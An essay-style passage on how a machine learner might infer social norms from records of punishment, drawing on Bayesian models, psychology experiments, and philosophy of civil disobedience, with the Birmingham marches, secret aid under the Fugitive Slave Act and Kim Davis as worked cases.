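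A learner with a shorter memory adapts faster but is less reliable. If it counts only the last ten sightings, six peaceful marches are enough to bring the score below one half. But if the police punish an act 60% of the time, the act's score will fall below one half by chance about 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for a learner that counts the last hundred.

Leibo and colleagues point out that legislatures and courts can change a law deliberately and quickly, whereas unwritten norms usually change slowly. A learner that read the statute book could therefore revise its verdict sooner, on the day a new law took effect. That might be too early, because enforcement does not always follow the text. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a road with a limit of 65 miles an hour, where drivers may expect one another to do 75. A good report of the norms there would give both speeds and say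 who enforces each.

In all these cases the learner lags behind the reform but does not hinder it. Its score has no effect on the police or the marchers, so the peaceful marches continue and the verdict eventually changes. The defence therefore rebuts the charge of status quo lock-in as long as the learner is passive.

### When the report becomes a decision

This defence fails once somebody uses the learner's report of the norms to decide what to refuse, flag or punish. The mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tested for policing groups of AI agents shows how small the step from reporting to punishing is. Its checker receives a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, and is instructed to consider nothing else. It reports a clear violation as 1 and no violation as 0, and a 1 gets the agent removed.

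The lag calculation shows what this can do to a reform. Suppose that the police would no longer stop a march on their own initiative, but that a system flags every march while the learner's score is at least one half. The police stop a share q of the marches it flags, and these go into the record as punished. After 1,000 punished sightings and m more marches, the full-history score is on average

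(1,000 + qm) / (1,000 + m)

and it falls below one half when m exceeds 500/(0.5 − q). For the learner that counts only the last 100 sightings, m must exceed 50/(1 − q), provided q is below one half.

| Share of flagged marches that police stop | Marches needed, counting all history | Marches needed, counting the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,001 | 51 |
| 25% | 2,001 | 67 |
| 40% | 5,001 | 84 |
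| 60% | never | never, on average |

In the bottom row the score settles around 0.6. The system keeps flagging marches because the police stop them, and the police stop them because the system flags them. A chance run of lenient decisions would eventually break this loop for the learner with the short memory, but the learner that counts all history would probably stay stuck. The report "police stop most marches" is accurate throughout, so checking it against the records would reveal no error.

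Learners can even create a norm that nobody held. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established rules to learn. Each tentatively followed rules that it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that the rules did exist. The three converged on a shared set of rules, many of them silly, without any punishment.

Refusals have a less visible effect. If an assistant declines to help organise a march because the police have usually broken up marches, nobody is arrested and no false record appears, but there may be fewer marches to learn from. If they drop from one a week to one a month, even the learner that needs only 51 marches takes more than four years to catch up.

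A bare report can also influence what it describes, because hearing of a sanction can be enough to deter people. An outdated warning that marchers get arrested could keep people at home after the arrests have stopped, while an up-to-date report could encourage them to march. Leibo and colleagues describe norms that collapse quickly when people who privately dislike them discover that saying so has become less risky. Such people would learn this from a report that "police broke up every march until last spring and none since", so a learner has good reason to give dates and numbers instead of a one-word verdict.

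Leibo and colleagues considered whether powerful AI systems might shape the feedback they learn from. In their 2025 essay, they call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when somebody tries to manipulate it, but they do not give a mechanism. In the marching case, the designer could partly fix the problem by leaving every flagged march out of the count, so that the learner never learns from punishments it helped to cause. But while the system flags all marches, this leaves nothing to count. It would have to leave some marches unflagged at random and learn from those. If it left one march in ten unflagged, and the police left those marches alone, the learner that counts its last 100 sightings would need about 510 marches to collect the 51 unpunished ones it requires.

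## The inferential view: punishment is evidence about the punisher too

An arrest is evidence about the police as well as the person they arrest. Someone who saw Birmingham's officers stop fifty-two people walking along a pavement could conclude that the walkers had done wrong, or that the officers cared about something other than justice. The simple enforcement-based learner allows for only the first explanation, whereas a learner that uses joint inference allows for both.

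### Two kinds of authority

As an invented example, suppose there are only two kinds of authority. A just authority punishes wrong acts with probability 0.9 and innocent ones with probability 0.05. A self-serving authority punishes both with probability 0.9. The learner initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to a certain act being wrong, then sees an authority punish it.

If the learner is certain that the authority is just, Bayes' rule gives

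P(wrong | punished) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If the learner thinks the authority is just with probability 0.8, the chance that an innocent act is punished rises to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. Replacing 0.05 with 0.22 in the formula lowers the result to 0.64. The punishment is weaker evidence of wrongness because an unjust authority could also explain it.

Now take an act that the learner already thinks is almost certainly harmless, with a prior probability of wrongness of 0.05. The learner again trusts the authority with probability 0.8. It has four combinations to consider:

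| Authority and act | Probability before | Chance of punishment | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just, wrong | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Just, innocent | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Self-serving, wrong | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Self-serving, innocent | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The two "wrong" rows add up to 0.18, so the punishment has made the act look only a little worse. The two "just" rows add up to 0.29, down from 0.8, so the learner has learned mostly about the authority.

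Further punishments change little. They soon rule out the second row, but the other three rows predict punishment equally well, so their relative probabilities never change. The probability that the act is wrong levels off at 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21. With the earlier prior of 0.3, it levels off at 0.68. In general, if s is the initial probability that the authority is self-serving, punishments can together multiply the odds that the act is wrong by at most 1/s, which is five here. The simple learner's score has no such limit and would stand at 1 after every punishment.

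### Working backwards from the punishment

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) give a fuller model of how people make this inference, which they call inverse planning. An observer has a rough idea of how authorities choose punishments and works backwards from an authority's choice to the beliefs and motives that would best explain it.

In the observer's mental model, an authority faces several possible responses p, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. It values each one as follows:

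U(p) = α_target U_target(p) + α₀ α_justice U_justice(p) + α₁ α_self U_self(p)

U_target is the effect on the person punished. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative the harsher the punishment. U_self is what the authority itself gains or loses, for instance by keeping a fine. The weights α_justice, α_self and α_target represent the authority's motives. The first two range from 0 to 1, and α_target ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. An authority with a negative α_target likes to see this person suffer, and one with a positive α_target wants to protect him. The constants α₀ and α₁ only set the scale.

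U_justice measures how well the punishment fits the act. In slightly simplified notation,

harshness(p) = a × harm(p) − b × wrongness + c

where harm(p) is how much the punishment hurts and a, b and c are constants. U_justice is highest when harshness is zero. It falls if the punishment is too lenient, and also if it is too harsh, at a rate set by another constant, γ. This is the only place where the wrongness of the act enters the authority's decision. An authority with α_justice near zero therefore punishes in much the same way whatever the person did, and its punishments carry little information about the act.

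The observer does not expect authorities to choose perfectly. The probability of each response is proportional to exp(β U(p)), where β sets how reliably the authority picks the option it values most. If β is 2 and punishing is worth one unit more than doing nothing, the authority is about 7.4 times as likely to punish. Bayes' rule then gives

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

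The last factor is what the observer believed beforehand. In the invented example, it was the column of probabilities before the punishment.

Radkani and colleagues built their model to describe people, but its structure would also suit a machine. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* already treat possible rules as hypotheses, and the paper suggests that sanctions would give such agents both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply. With joint inference, the agents would also form hypotheses about whoever imposes the sanctions.

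### Punishment in imaginary villages

To control what participants believed beforehand, Radkani and colleagues invented six societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments. In one, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's concern for justice, bias and selfishness, mostly on seven-point scales. They did this once before learning what the authority did and again for each of the three possible responses. The researchers registered their predictions and analyses in advance for three experiments, with 358, 535 and 361 people.

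The first experiment varied what participants knew about either the act or the authority's concern for justice. When participants were told that the authority cared about justice but were given no information about the act, punishment made the act seem about 1.3 points more wrong than inaction did. Harsh punishment added about 0.6 of a point over mild punishment. When participants were told that the authority did not particularly care about justice, the gap between punishment and inaction shrank by about 0.6 of a point. Roughly half the effect remained, so participants gave this authority's punishments less weight but did not ignore them.

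Judgements of the authority depended on the act in the same way. An authority that punished a plainly wrong act seemed 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one that did nothing, but an authority that punished a harmless act seemed about 1.5 points less concerned than one that did nothing.

The second experiment made the authority an ally or a competitor of the person it caught. People who did not already know whether the act was wrong tended to learn more from an unexpected response, such as an ally's punishment or a competitor's leniency. The third experiment made punishing costly or profitable for the authority. Participants saw authorities that acted against their own interest as less selfish and more just. This did not change how wrong they thought the act was, perhaps because they already knew from the scenarios whether it was harmful.

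The model fitted these answers well. With its settings fixed by the first experiment, its predictions for the other two correlated with people's changes of belief at 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for justice, 0.90 for bias and 0.65 for selfishness. Simple regressions based on the harm to the target and the authority's losses did worse on all four, reaching at most 0.70, 0.45, 0.81 and 0.49 respectively. Because the correlations are between averages over many participants, they show that the model describes a typical observer well but don't show that it could predict a particular person's conclusions.

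Radkani and Saxe (2023) had tested a simpler model on 100 people in a paper also titled *What people learn from punishment*. They asked participants how morally wrong the act was "in this society". Someone who answers "very wrong" may mean only that the villagers have a norm against daxing, or may now personally think daxing is wrong. A machine that learned as the participants did could conclude that an act is wrong because the society has a norm against it. It needs separate variables for whether a norm exists and whether the act is wrong, since a fair-minded official may enforce a bad rule because it is the rule.

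### Shared evidence and lasting disagreement

Radkani and colleagues ran a fourth experiment, also preregistered, to test whether learners with different starting beliefs would agree after seeing enough punishments. Participants read that an authority harshly punished four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 had first learned that daxing was harmful. A second group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but had read that the authority was just. After the four punishments, the groups' ratings differed by only about 0.05 points for the wrongness of daxing and 0.3 for the authority's concern for justice.

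A third group, of 56 people, had learned beforehand that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, they and the first group were still 2.0 points apart on whether daxing was wrong. They also ended up 1.7 points apart on the authority, although neither group had known anything about its motives at the start. People who thought daxing was harmful took the punishments as the authority doing its job, while those who thought it was harmless took them as bullying. The model predicted both disagreements without assuming that anyone reasoned badly.

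Two machines that observed the same arrests in Birmingham could diverge in this way if one started with the assumption that marches were harmful and the other with the assumption that they were harmless. Each further arrest would tend to raise the first machine's estimate of the police's reliability and lower the second's. With joint inference, more records don't necessarily make a learner more confident in the authorities' view or bring it closer to the truth.

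The village scenarios differ greatly from life in a real city, and all the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States reading about strangers. Punishment also never backfired so fully in these experiments that it made an act seem morally right. Radkani and colleagues explain that this would require observers who think an authority may gain specifically by repressing right acts, and neither the scenarios nor the model included such an authority. Punishment does seem to backfire outside the experiments. Radkani and Saxe cite research from the early 2000s on young adults and music file-sharing. The harsher the penalty, the more unethical file-sharing seemed to those who had never done it, and the less unethical it seemed to those who had.

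### What people infer when they know less

Onlookers often know nothing about who punished or why. In *Crime Because Punishment?*, Bregant, Caruso and Shaw studied what people conclude from punishment alone. They told 91 people about a planet where aliens who "blick" are punished and aliens who "gomp" are not. 90% judged blicking morally worse, and 92% judged it more harmful. Another 91 people read that the aliens punished those who did one act without disliking them, and disliked those who did the other act without punishing them. These participants split almost evenly on which act was morally worse, but 65% thought the punished act was more harmful, and only 19% thought the disliked act was.

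Punishment had much weaker effects on judgments of familiar acts. Bregant and colleagues described four illegal acts to 404 people and said that most places punished two of them and not the other two. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated an act's harmfulness at 36 on average when they believed it was punished and 29 when they did not. The effect was clear for carrying a switchblade (47 against 35) and for bringing firewood into a state park from another part of the country (42 against 32), but negligible for taking home something an employer planned to throw away (23 against 21). This is roughly what joint inference predicts, since people have firmer views about familiar acts than about blicking. But participants in these experiments were told nothing about the punishers' motives, so a simpler theory, in which punishment just nudges opinion, would also explain the results.

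A law can have a similar effect without any punishment. In *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes four experiments she ran with two colleagues on 1,053 people. Participants read about acts in fictitious countries, such as burning a flag or abandoning a shopping cart, and rated the same act as more wrong when the description called it illegal. The effect persisted, though it may have been smaller, when the laws came from a totalitarian government that gave citizens no say. A careful joint reasoner should discount such laws heavily, but these participants evidently still gave them some weight. But when the law conflicted with what local residents thought acceptable, the effect was no longer significant. *Between Law and Conscience*, an earlier version of the work, proposes that people use legality as a rule of thumb for morality, particularly if they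 regard respect for authority as a virtue.

People may also pay little attention to how carefully an authority reached its decision. Across four studies in *Law and moral order*, participants judged questionable conduct more acceptable after an exoneration than after a conviction, but closing the case without charges had about the same effect as an exoneration. A learner should not copy this inattention, because a court that has heard both sides usually has more information than a prosecutor who drops a case. Disagreement between authorities seems to make people more careful. *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches* reports that legislatures and courts have less influence on moral judgement when they contradict each other.

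The most direct evidence on protest comes from how people judge the punisher. In *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, Alam and Rai (2025) told 528 people about John, whom the police punished for protesting peacefully in a park with a megaphone. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty. In both versions, the penalty was a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the police's legitimacy at 3.15 when John opposed corruption and 4.50 when he opposed the animal-cruelty laws. They also said they would be less willing to obey the police who had punished the anti-corruption protester (4.78 against 5.49).

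A third experiment, with 608 people, also varied the police department's reputation, either for transparency and fairness or for corruption and bias. A good reputation raised legitimacy ratings by about 0.6 of a point, while agreement with the protest lowered them by 1.1. Reputation had no detectable effect on willingness to obey. Alam and Rai found the same pattern in 272 people with criminal records.

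Alam and Rai's fifth experiment tested the Bayesian account directly. If people reason as Radkani and colleagues propose, they should give more weight to an authority's reputation when they feel less strongly about the act. So Alam and Rai had the police fine a man for handing out fliers without a permit, and the fliers either discouraged littering or defended it. Participants again rated the police as less legitimate when they punished the anti-litter campaigner (3.36) than when they punished the defender of litter (4.50).

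These results support one half of the inferential view, since people thought worse of an authority that punished an act they approved of. They give less support to the other half, that trust in an authority determines how much people learn from its punishments. *The Limits of Legitimacy*, an earlier version of Alam and Rai's work, reports that a punisher's legitimacy had a mixed effect on how people judged the act. The experiments are not a decisive test of the Bayesian model, because most people have a settled view about litter and so had little to learn about it from the police. But they suggest that people rely more on their own opinion of an act than one might expect from the model, which treats act and authority evenly.

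### What a joint learner would make of the march

A learner that used joint inference would consider the marchers' orderly conduct as well as their arrests. If it had seen people walk in groups before, it might start with the probabilities in the table, 0.05 that such an act is wrong and 0.8 that the police are trustworthy. The arrests would then raise the probability of wrongness only to 0.18 and lower the probability that the police are trustworthy to 0.29. Even if the learner treated the fifty-two arrests as separate decisions, the probability of wrongness could not rise above 0.21.

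A learner that knew less about walking and started at 0.3 would reach 0.64 and agree with the police. It would do better if it also considered how the city treated other groups. In the invented year described earlier, twenty parades took place without the commission's approval, and the police broke up only the two civil-rights marches.

A joint learner can use all twenty events together. Suppose that a biased authority punishes its opponents with probability 0.9 whatever they do, but treats everybody else as a just authority would. If parading without the commission's approval were wrong, either kind of authority would almost certainly have punished at least some of the eighteen other parades, so the learner can conclude that such parading is innocent. A just authority would then break up both civil-rights marches with probability 0.05², or 0.0025, and a biased one with probability 0.9²,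 or 0.81. The two punishments are therefore 324 times as likely under a biased authority, and the learner's trust in the authority falls from 0.8 to about 0.01.

In this example, the unequal enforcement that misled the simple learner reveals the authority's bias. Connor's threat to jail Lola Hendricks is also evidence of hostility towards the people he was supposed to treat impartially.

The learner would then carry its distrust into other cases. If it trusted Birmingham's police with probability 0.29, seeing them punish some unrelated act would raise the probability that the act was wrong only from 0.3 to 0.37. That may be too little, because officers who persecute marchers may be reliable about drunk driving. A better learner would estimate bias separately for each group of targets and self-interest separately for each kind of case, though it would need more data.

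### Where the starting beliefs come from

A designer who sets the learner's initial trust can decide much of the outcome in advance. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.99 that the police are just and 0.05 that marching is wrong. One punishment raises the second probability to 0.45, and another, independent one raises it to 0.80. A very trusting learner can therefore conclude that an act is probably wrong even if it started with the opposite view. A more suspicious learner makes the opposite error and learns too little from punishment. If it assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the authority being just, one punishment raises the probability that the act is wrong from 0.30 to only 0.32. With so little trust in the federal courts, it would have learned almost nothing from the conviction of Kasper, who campaigned to drive black pupils out of a school.

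A learner that was even more cynical about the punisher could treat punishment as evidence that an act was right. Suppose the learner is certain that a regime punishes right acts with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3. If it initially gave an act a 0.3 probability of being wrong, seeing the regime punish that act would lower the probability to about 0.13. This may be a sensible inference about a secret police force that hunts dissidents. If the learner assumed the same about an ordinary court, it would take the punishment of burglars as evidence that burglary was right.

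The learner cannot determine how much to trust the authority by collecting more punishments of the same act, because a just authority punishing a wrong act and a self-serving authority punishing an innocent one produce identical records. It needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as the comparison with other groups' parades or the authority's response to acts that almost everyone condemns. Radkani and Saxe found that, when an act was plainly harmful, people's opinion of the authority changed most when it did nothing. A learner in Birmingham could have checked how hard the police looked for whoever bombed Shuttlesworth's house.

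Procedure also affects how much a learner should trust an authority, and the one-sided hearing behind the Birmingham injunction was a reason to trust less. A learner has reason to trust an authority more if it punishes its friends, punishes against its own interests, or leaves its critics alone when it could easily have silenced them.

Authorities can fake some of this evidence if they know what observers are looking for. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) extends the model to punishers who care what an audience will infer about them. The extended model reproduces the broad pattern of several earlier experiments. In one, people could give up part of a 50-cent stake to punish a stranger for splitting money unfairly. They punished more often and more heavily when someone who would soon decide whether to trust them could see it.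 In another, people punished less often when they would be paid a small amount for it, presumably because they did not want to look greedy.

In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises authorities to make a punishment look proportionate and motivated by concern for the person punished. That is reasonable advice for a parent, but a police chief could also follow it to mislead a learner. The learner should therefore give more weight to evidence the authority did not expect anyone to examine, such as internal records or the permits a clerk issued before any controversy.

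Comparing cases also requires a judgement about which cases are alike. In the parade calculation, a civil-rights march and any other group's parade counted as the same kind of act. A Birmingham official would have said that marches against segregation threatened public order in a way that other parades did not. Kasper could have made the opposite complaint, that a federal court had silenced him while leaving campaigners for desegregation free to speak. To accept the marchers' complaint and reject his, the learner needs a standard by which driving children out of a school is a relevant difference and asking to be served at a lunch counter is not, and it cannot get that standard from records of who punished whom.

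## Recognising civil disobedience by its outward signs

Records of punishment often show how somebody broke a rule as well as who punished him. A burglar works at night and runs from the police, while the Birmingham marchers announced their march beforehand, walked in daylight and let the police arrest them. Philosophers have long used such differences to tell civil disobedience from ordinary crime. A learner that used them could record that the authorities punished an act and that it was probably a protest, without first deciding whether the protesters were right.

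### Four accounts

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. By "public" Rawls means that protesters act openly, give fair notice and appeal to principles of justice that their fellow citizens share. He compares the act to public speech, and thinks violence or interference with other people's civil liberties would obscure the message. Protesters break a law, but they show respect for the legal system as a whole, which he calls fidelity to law, by accepting the legal consequences.

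Rawls meant this account only for nearly just democracies, and he treats two other kinds of lawbreaking separately. A pacifist who refuses to serve in the army engages in conscientious refusal, because he declines to take part in something and need not hope to persuade the majority. If he disobeyed in secret, Rawls would call it conscientious evasion, for which his example is secretly breaking a fugitive slave law.

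King (1963) had already set a similar standard in *Letter From a Birmingham Jail*. He wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty", and contrasted this with segregationists, who evaded or defied the law. The organisers in Birmingham had first tried to negotiate with the city's merchants, then held workshops where volunteers asked themselves whether they could take a blow without hitting back.

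Campaigns like Birmingham's shaped Rawls's account, but a chapter in *Protest and Dissent* argues that it does not describe them adequately. King wanted to create a crisis that would force the city to negotiate, whereas Rawls held that civil disobedience may warn but is not itself a threat. King also wrote that he would have helped Jews in Nazi Germany even though it was illegal. People could seldom have given such help openly, so he presumably allowed exceptions to his own rule about openness.

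The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2023) drops several of Rawls's conditions in *Expert Report*, written for the court cases of two climate activists in British Columbia. She requires a conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy by communicating with people, without coercing or terrorising them. She does not require advance notice, because the authorities could use it to stop the protest. She leaves nonviolence out of the definition, since a peaceful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor damage to property. She also leaves out fidelity to law, because requiring it would exclude Gandhi, whose aims were revolutionary. But she thinks nonviolence, and fidelity to law in a working democracy, help to show whether an act is defensible.

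Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, keeps a narrower definition of civil disobedience as public, nonviolent, non-evasive and broadly respectful. But she argues that principled lawbreaking can be justified, and can even be a duty, when it is none of these things. Her category of uncivil disobedience includes leaks, riots and other acts that are covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive.

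For a learner, the difference between Brownlee and Delmas matters most when people act in secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Brownlee and others count a secret act as civil if the person later takes responsibility for it. Edward Snowden, who secretly copied documents about American surveillance and then identified himself, would qualify. Delmas would class such acts as uncivil and ask separately whether they were justified. A learner that followed her would need to look for principled violations well beyond civil disobedience.

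### Why the signs are evidence of sincerity

Openness is evidence of sincerity because it requires a sacrifice. An ordinary offender who acts in public gives up his best chance of escaping, and one who announces his plans gives the police time to stop him. Rawls writes that to be completely open and nonviolent is to "give bond of one's sincerity". Accepting a jail sentence is an even greater sacrifice. Nonviolence is consistent with wanting to persuade people, but it is weaker evidence by itself, since shoplifters and speeding drivers are usually nonviolent too.

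The strength of a sign as evidence of principle depends on how much more often principled offenders show it than other offenders do. In an invented example, one in five people who break a certain law do so on principle. If 80% of the principled offenders act openly, compared with 5% of the others, acting openly multiplies the odds that an offender is principled by 16 and raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.80. If 70% of principled offenders also accept their punishment, compared with 10% of the others, and the two signs are independent within each group, an offender who shows both is principled with a probability of about 0.97. For an offender who hides, the probability is only about 0.05.

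These figures would change with the penalty. If the law were so harsh that 95% of principled offenders hid as well, hiding would not be evidence of motive, and the probability would stay at 0.20. The figures would also change if acting openly brought rewards. If 40% of unprincipled offenders then acted openly, openness would only double the odds, and the probability would rise to 0.33.

People can also accept punishment for other reasons. Brownlee warns that a person may do so to become a martyr, and quotes King, who described accepting undeserved punishment as a powerful weapon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the outward features of an act from the person's inward attitudes, and gives the example of people who want to overthrow their government but use civil tactics because those tactics work.

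A learner could also look at a person's conduct over time. Delmas (2015), in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, sets out four marks by which Brownlee identifies a conscientious conviction. The person acts on the belief consistently, judges other people by it, does not evade the consequences of holding it, and is willing to explain it. Delmas objects that these marks exclude many beliefs we would ordinarily call convictions. On Brownlee's account, a conviction with all four marks may still be mistaken.

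### A procedure for sorting violations

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns similar criteria into a procedure for an institution that monitors people and software agents. It defines disobedience as intentionally violating a norm and distinguishes four types. A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time commits direct disobedience. If it speeds because a passenger needs a hospital, it has a claim to an exception. Activists engage in civil disobedience when they post banned images of breasts to argue that a social media site should allow pictures of breastfeeding and cancer self-examination. The fourth type is trolling, as when a rich owner has his car speed everywhere to show that he can afford the fines.

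The types differ in four properties, and Slavkovik and colleagues add unintentional violations for comparison:

| | Direct disobedience | Exception | Civil disobedience | Trolling | Unintentional violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument offered | None | Justification | Explanation | None | Excuse |
| Attitude to publicity | Hides | Indifferent | Wants it | Wants it | Indifferent |
| Attitude to the sanction | Avoids it | Avoids it | Accepts it | Accepts it | Avoids it |
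| Expectation | None | The rule will not apply | The rule will change | The sanction will change | None |

Here, a justification is a reason not to punish the agent, an excuse is a reason the agent could not help breaking the rule, and an explanation of civil disobedience gives reasons for changing the rule. The table is slightly stricter than the accompanying text, under which a direct offender may offer excuses or explanations but not justifications.

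When something happens, the institution opens a case and goes through these steps in order:

1. It works out which norms apply and whether the agent broke one. If not, it classes the agent as obedient.
2. If information is missing or inconsistent, it amends the record, notes why, and checks again for a violation.
3. If the agent has a justification that holds up, and the institution's policy allows a waiver, it classes the case as an exception.
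4. If the agent has an excuse that holds up, it classes the violation as unintentional.
5. It classes the case as civil disobedience if the agent declared the act publicly, gave an explanation that holds up, is ready to accept the sanction, and presented the act as an attempt to reform the rule. All four conditions must hold.
6. It classes the case as trolling if the agent declared the act publicly, gave no reason at all, showed signs such as boasting, and seems to want the punishment.
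7. It classes everything else as direct disobedience.

Direct disobedience is therefore the residual class. It contains selfish offenders, but also anyone whose claim to belong elsewhere failed a check.

The institution's response depends on the class. It punishes direct disobedience and audits the case, which may lead it to improve its monitoring. It is usually more lenient towards unintentional violations, and it waives or reduces the penalty for exceptions. It punishes trolls and gives them no say in reform, though their behaviour may prompt a review of the penalties. It normally punishes civil disobedience too, but also logs the protest so that a later review can consider changing the norm.

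An explanation holds up, at a minimum, if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of what happened, and does not conflict with reliable evidence. The institution does not have to agree that the rule is unjust. The conditions also do not require nonviolence, so an arsonist who gave his name, waited for the police and demanded a change in the law could count as civil, though Rawls would exclude him.

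Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the procedure empirically, because they thought a toy system would teach them less than conceptual analysis. They assume that only one system of norms is in force and, implicitly, that the institution never makes mistakes. Both assumptions matter once anyone applies the procedure to real protests. They leave appeals against the institution's decisions to future work.

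### The Birmingham march

An institution that made no mistakes would have dismissed the charge of parading without a permit at the first step, since the U.S. Supreme Court eventually ruled against the ordinance as written. The injunction is a harder case because the Court upheld the ministers' convictions for disobeying it.

The ministers publicly announced and explained their plans. They also denounced the injunction, although their main target was segregation. In his letter, King accepts that a city may require parade permits but objects to using that requirement to preserve segregation. The march therefore counts as an attempt to reform the rule if such attempts include protests against how officials apply it.

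If the condition applied only to the rule a protester broke, it would exclude a good deal of civil disobedience. Rawls and Brownlee both accept indirect disobedience, in which people break one law to protest against another. Rawls points out that somebody who objects to a harsh law against treason should not have to commit treason to protest against it. Similarly, an anti-war protester who occupies a government office may not object to trespass law, in which case he would fail the condition.

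The ministers' attitude to punishment is also ambiguous, because they went to jail but contested their convictions. Slavkovik and colleagues count an agent as ready for the sanction if he signals that he will accept enforcement and does not seek a waiver. If contesting a conviction counts as seeking a waiver, the march falls into the residual class with the speeding taxi. Some philosophers expect a civil disobedient to plead guilty. Others, including Delmas, ask only that he submit to arrest and prosecution, and by that looser standard the march counts as civil disobedience.

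### Secret help to people escaping slavery

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a federal crime to hide people who had escaped from slavery. Many helpers worked in secret, since acting openly would have exposed the people they were hiding as well as themselves. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* classes such help as uncivil because it was covert and evasive.

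A secret helper fails the procedure's conditions on publicity and on accepting the sanction. If the police catch her, she can offer the justification that she was saving someone from slavery, but an institution that enforced the Act would not have allowed a waiver on that ground. She therefore falls into the residual class, so the institution punishes her, does not log a protest, and may use the audit to get better at catching people like her.

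Brownlee suggests testing for opportunism by checking whether the offender benefited personally from breaking the law. This would separate the helper from the taxi, because the taxi arrived sooner, whereas an unpaid helper gained nothing and risked prison. A designer could add a class for secret violations that bring the offender no benefit, and log them too, but the institution would still see only the helpers it caught. Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that some whistleblowers act anonymously, but they leave whistleblowing out of their design.

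### Kim Davis

Kim Davis was the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky. In June 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Davis objected on religious grounds and stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples. A federal judge ordered her to resume. She refused in front of reporters, and on 3 September the judge jailed her for contempt. He released her five days later, after her deputies had begun to issue licences.

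Davis easily meets the publicity condition. She also gave reasons and proposed a change, asking for licences that did not carry her name. Her record on accepting punishment is about as mixed as the ministers'. She went to jail rather than comply or resign, but she had asked the courts for an exemption and appealed when they refused.

| Condition | Birmingham march | Secret help to people escaping slavery | Kim Davis |
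|---|---|---|---|
| Declared the act publicly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gave an explanation | Yes | Not while hiding | Yes, along with a claim to an exemption |
| Tried to reform the rule | Yes, if protest against its use counts | No | Partly |
| Was ready for the sanction | Went to jail, but contested the convictions | No | Went to jail, but sought an exemption |
| Resulting class | Civil or direct | Direct | Civil or direct |

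The march and Davis's refusal both pass if being ready for the sanction means going to jail when a judge orders it, and both fail if it means not contesting the punishment. A designer could separate them on the grounds that the ministers challenged the injunction as invalid for everybody, while Davis mainly wanted an exemption for herself. This would fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists officials who refuse to issue licences to same-sex couples under conscientious objection. But the distinction separates reformers from objectors, whatever their cause. A pacifist who wanted only to be excused from the army would fail along with Davis, while a segregationist who demanded an end to all desegregation orders, and went quietly to jail for it, would pass along with King.

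Rawls has two further criteria that might separate the cases. One is that protesters should appeal to shared principles of justice and not to religious doctrine alone. Davis relied on her faith but also claimed religious freedom under the Constitution, and King cited Augustine and Aquinas as well as the First Amendment. To apply the criterion, a learner would have to judge which principles the community shares and whether each appeal to them is sound.

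The other criterion, that civil disobedience should not interfere with other people's liberties, is more promising because it distinguishes the marchers, who kept to the sidewalk and obstructed nobody, from Davis, who used a public office to deny couples a licence in their own county. But a shopkeeper could have complained that a sit-in interfered with his freedom to choose his customers. The learner would again need a standard from outside the records, this time for which liberties deserve protection.

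A sincere lawbreaker can have a bad cause, as Kasper's campaign against school desegregation suggested. Delmas notes that people sometimes resist a just law that they wrongly believe is unjust. Rawls notes that a state may forbid human sacrifice no matter how devout the people who practise it are.

### Logging protests for people to review

A defender of the procedure can reply that the log only has to bring protests to the attention of people who can judge the causes for themselves. On this view, Davis and the ministers both belong in the log, and reviewing her case takes the reviewers a few hours.

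Davis's case even offers some support for this reply. In 2016 Kentucky's legislature removed clerks' names from the marriage licence form, which met one of her objections without denying anybody a licence. Reviewers who thought she was wrong to refuse could still have found a useful suggestion in her protest.

Punishing protesters while logging their complaints also lets the institution put off deciding who was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt's point that officials who excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse unjustified lawbreaking by mistake. But this caution means that protesters are punished even when they were right. Many theorists think states should treat civil disobedients leniently because their protests can correct injustices and strengthen democracy. Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure would allow lighter penalties.

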